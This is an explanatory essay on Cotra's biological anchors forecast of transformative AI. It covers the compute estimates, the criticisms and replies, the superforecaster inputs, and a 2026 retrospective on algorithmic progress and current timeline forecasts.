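The last factor, the FLOP needed for each signal, is the hardest to defend. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated a single neuron is. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. This took a network with five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron. Running one of their deep networks for every neuron in a human brain would take roughly 10^21 FLOP/s, 10,000 times the top of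 Carlsmith's range.

That figure is probably far too high for a forecast of AI. A network trained to copy a neuron may use more computation than the neuron's job requires, and much of what it copies may not matter for thinking. Shiu's fly model predicted feeding behaviour with simulated neurons that did little more than add up their inputs, with the total decaying over time. But the experiment does show that a critic can raise the estimate a great deal without making absurd claims about neurons.

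### From a brain to a training run

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be about ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for a less efficient design. With Carlsmith's central figure, that means about 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which the model handles as much data as a person does in one second. For a model processing text, a subjective second covers three or four words.

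A brain's speed does not tell anyone how long the training has to last. Cotra's main method splits this into two further quantities:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon × number of examples**

The number of examples depends on the size of the model, as in the scaling laws for language models. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for guessing the next word, but it could be months for planning a scientific project. With a horizon of 32 seconds and 3 × 10^14 examples, the formula gives about 10^32 FLOP.

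Since nobody knew the right horizon, Cotra used three ranges. She added three estimates based on other biological quantities and weighted all six, which she called anchors, by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns roughly as a child does, over 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^32 | 15% |
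| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All of them are too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate greatly, partly because machines usually do worse than nature on comparable measures, and partly because DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays a computer game, had already used about 10^23 FLOP and was clearly nowhere near transforming the world.

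For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm. The genome anchor uses Kurzweil's 800 million bytes only to set the number of weights, and separately counts the computation needed to find their values.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. A range that wide would be useless for most purposes, and it gives a usable date only because the amount of computing developers can afford grows exponentially.

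### When developers can afford it

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040, doubling every two years or slightly more. She based the second figure on the reasoning that the largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow several times that for a sufficiently promising project. She capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The Manhattan Project had cost about 1.7 per cent of a year's American GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years.

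Suppose that the medium-horizon anchor is right. By Cotra's later price estimate, a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would perform 3.8 × 10^27. If algorithms had become four times as efficient since 2020, the transformative run would need 7.5 × 10^33 FLOP, about two million times as much. Taking two and a half years as the halving time for algorithms, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

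**1.32 (chips) × 1.32 (algorithms) × 1.41 (spending) ≈ 2.5**

At that rate a two-millionfold gain takes 16 years, which puts the date at 2041. The short-horizon anchor requires 300 times less computing and gives a date around 2035, only six years earlier.

Cotra's model does this for the whole range of requirements and lets the growth slow as spending and chip prices reach their limits. It gave an 8 per cent chance that the computing would be affordable by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the medians for her conservative and aggressive assumptions as 2090 and 2040.

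In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had corrected her estimate of hardware prices. A newer chip gave two to three times as much computing per dollar as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and programs were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections made computing nearly ten times cheaper, but in the model a factor of ten equals less than three years of growth.

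Most of the change must therefore have come from other factors, chiefly a lower standard for what the model had to do. Cotra had pictured a model that could do nearly all scientific work. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it would soon produce models that could do the rest. She also thought a model could learn to write research code from short tasks.

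### The same model with other people's numbers

A 2022 forecasting tournament offers a test of how much the hardware objection matters in this model. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, about several quantities that Cotra had assumed. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

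| Assumption | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices halve every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computing needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest run doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra about chips but more optimistic about algorithms, although the question about algorithms covered only image recognition. Spending made the largest difference to the date, and their spending forecast was also the first to be exceeded. According to Hadshar, by 2023 developers had paid more for a single training run than the superforecasters expected anyone to pay by the end of 2024.

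The superforecasters did not accept the rest of the model either. With their inputs, it gives about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave 3.75 per cent, with transformative AI defined by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent. Most of their scepticism was therefore about whether enough computing would transform the economy at all, rather than about chips. That doubt is closer to Lanier's objection.

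### A thousandfold error

Kurzweil's claim that a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing rate hardly moves the date is partly true of Cotra's model too. In the lifetime anchor, if the brain is 1,000 times faster than estimated, matching it takes 1,000 times as much computing. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, this delays the date by about seven and a half years. Once spending reaches its cap and grows only as fast as the economy, the delay is about 12 years.

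The horizon anchors are more sensitive to the brain's speed, because a faster brain implies a larger model, which needs more training examples. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 1,000 times as many weights should train on 1,000 times as much data, so the training compute rises a millionfold and the delay doubles to about 15 years. If each neuron needed a deep network of its own, the brain's rate would be about a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and the training compute would rise by a factor of 10^12. Cotra's limits on spending and chip prices could then put the date beyond 2100, or mean that the training never becomes affordable.

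Exponential growth therefore makes the forecast tolerant of errors in its estimates, but only while the growth continues. With enough doublings, even the computation required by the evolution anchor becomes affordable. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law would hold.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. To estimate a machine's FLOP from the brain's, a forecaster has to know how efficiently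 the machine's design will use them, and nobody knows that until the design exists.

He also expected a change of method that a smooth curve for algorithmic efficiency could not represent. Many people could build a working aeroplane by 1920, though nobody could in 1900. If the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would have thirty years to find better ones, so he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra predicted.

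A detail in Cotra's calculation supports the first point. To judge how much worse a machine would be than a brain, she looked at comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020, so someone who had made the same estimate in 2000 and then allowed for efficiency to double every two and a half years would have reached a requirement 256 times lower by 2020.

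Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the method on more limited grounds. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he describes the model's training run as a crude form of trial and error, and thinks the estimate is more likely to be too high, because people may find a cheaper method, than too low. He adds on his blog, Cold Takes, that the method does not pinpoint the most likely year. The defence is reasonable, but Karnofsky concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky. If brute force becomes affordable in 2050, and better ideas usually make brute force unnecessary, then the best guess should be earlier than 2050.

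*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay, explains when rough estimates of this kind can work. If someone multiplies five guesses and each is typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of

**2^√5 ≈ 4.7**

Averaging guesses is good enough when the plausible answers span many orders of magnitude, but it requires every guess to be roughly right. The essay argues that the amount of computing done by ancient worms has no connection with how hard it is to train an AI, and that including such a number in the average should make readers suspicious of the other numbers too.

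### The forecast in 2026

The most detailed retrospective is Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten early in 2026. He says Cotra correctly expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs and was fairly close on both spending and the price of computing. In Epoch AI's chip data since 2023, performance per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, compared with the 32 per cent she assumed.

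Cotra's large mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, but assumed slower progress than they had found, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on anything as broad as transformative AI. She estimated gains of about 30 per cent a year. Alexander uses Epoch's figure of threefold a year, and explains that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the obvious savings. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model.

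According to Alexander, the forecast expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the measured growth was a factor of 10.7. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply even slower growth, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Alexander cites a calculation by John Crox, who put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which includes AI's contribution to its own development. This moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

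This gives some support to critics of the software objection, since the forecast date was too late mainly because software improved faster than a cautious forecaster expected. The threefold rate is very uncertain, though, and the new date has not yet passed. The corrected model agrees with current opinion, which Alexander mentions in its favour, but this is weak evidence because the same recent progress shaped both.

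The anchors are harder to test, but recent training runs offer some evidence. The largest runs of 2025 used more than 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had become 3^5, or 243, times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10^26 was equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in Cotra's units. This is above the median of the lifetime anchor, yet no model has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. So that anchor was probably too low, as she suspected when she gave it a weight of 5 per cent. The short-horizon anchor required about 4,000 times as much compute as such a run, and the medium-horizon anchor about a million times as much.

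The long horizons look less necessary than they did in 2020. Next-token prediction has a very short horizon, yet models trained mostly on it can now complete software tasks that take people many hours. Karnofsky had allowed for this possibility. A model that can read half an essay and write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays.

Alexander and his critic disagree about whether Yudkowsky's change of method has happened. Alexander thinks it has not, since scaling has continued fairly smoothly. The critic cites reasoning models, and says that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much computing for training as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used a hundred times as much as the one before. If the first reasoning models brought a tenfold gain, as Ho estimated, they would move the date in Cotra's model by two and a half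 years. That would account for some of the error, but much less than the difference between 30 per cent and threefold every year.

Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late. His reasons have proved less accurate, because the improvement came from methods close to those of 2020, and Cotra's model would have predicted it with better inputs. She entered a single number for algorithmic progress where she should have entered a range. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, criticised this two years after the report appeared. A wide range would have given early dates a higher probability.

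### What each objection costs in years

A gap of a million, about the distance from the largest runs of 2025 to the medium-horizon anchor, is a convenient size for comparing the objections. Suppose that the computing used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year. Better price-performance contributes a factor of 1.49 and higher spending, including longer runs, the remaining 3.36. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 15 a year, and the time needed for a millionfold gain is

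**t = ln(1,000,000) / ln(15) ≈ 5.1 years**

The table repeats the calculation with one or two of the factors held constant. The rates are illustrative, so the results are not predictions of dates.

| What stops improving | Growth per year | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 5.1 |
| Price-performance | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Algorithms | 5 | 8.6 |
| Spending | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| Price-performance and spending | 3 | 12.6 |
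| Algorithms and spending | 1.49 | 34.6 |

If chips stop improving, as the usual hardware objection predicts, the forecast date moves back by less than a year. A complete halt in algorithmic progress moves it back by three and a half years. The end of rapid growth in spending causes the longest delay and is the most predictable of these halts, but it is not part of any of the three standard objections.

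The calculation treats the factors as independent, but they affect one another. Forethought's estimate for training runs of a fixed size implies that algorithms would have become only about 1.9 times as efficient each year. At that rate, with spending frozen, the millionfold gain would take about 13 years instead of 9.2. Investors might also lose interest if chips stopped getting cheaper, and then the fifth row of the table would apply instead of the second.

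The objection about the brain's complexity changes the size of the gap. If the true requirement is a thousand times larger, the time in the first row rises from 5.1 years to 7.7, and in the last row from 35 to 52. Whether growth will continue therefore matters even more to anyone who thinks the requirement is very uncertain.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters now mostly estimate the requirement from the performance of AI models instead of from biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will be able to replace human programmers at the leading AI company, meaning that the company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute this would take. In mid-2026 the group improved the model, and its predicted dates became slightly earlier. This approach avoids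 comparing a machine with a brain, but it requires another uncertain inference, from success on METR's tasks to success in a real company.

Other forecasters give more weight to limits on spending. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended the trend in time horizons and found that in about four years models would do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. It added that growth in computing would probably start to slow near the end of that period. If progress has not become self-sustaining by then, the later part of the forecast takes longer, as it does in the table when spending stops.

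Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training behind the reasoning models. It began as a tiny part of the cost, so companies could expand it greatly without spending much more in total. If it takes up 5 per cent of a training budget, making it ten times larger raises the total by 45 per cent. If it takes up half, the same expansion raises the total by 450 per cent. Companies can make the cheap expansions only once, so on this view the rapid progress of 2024 to 2026 is a poor guide to the years that follow, although new algorithms could make each step cheaper.

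The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, slightly less than the 47 per cent that Cotra's model gave in 2020 for affordable computing by that date.
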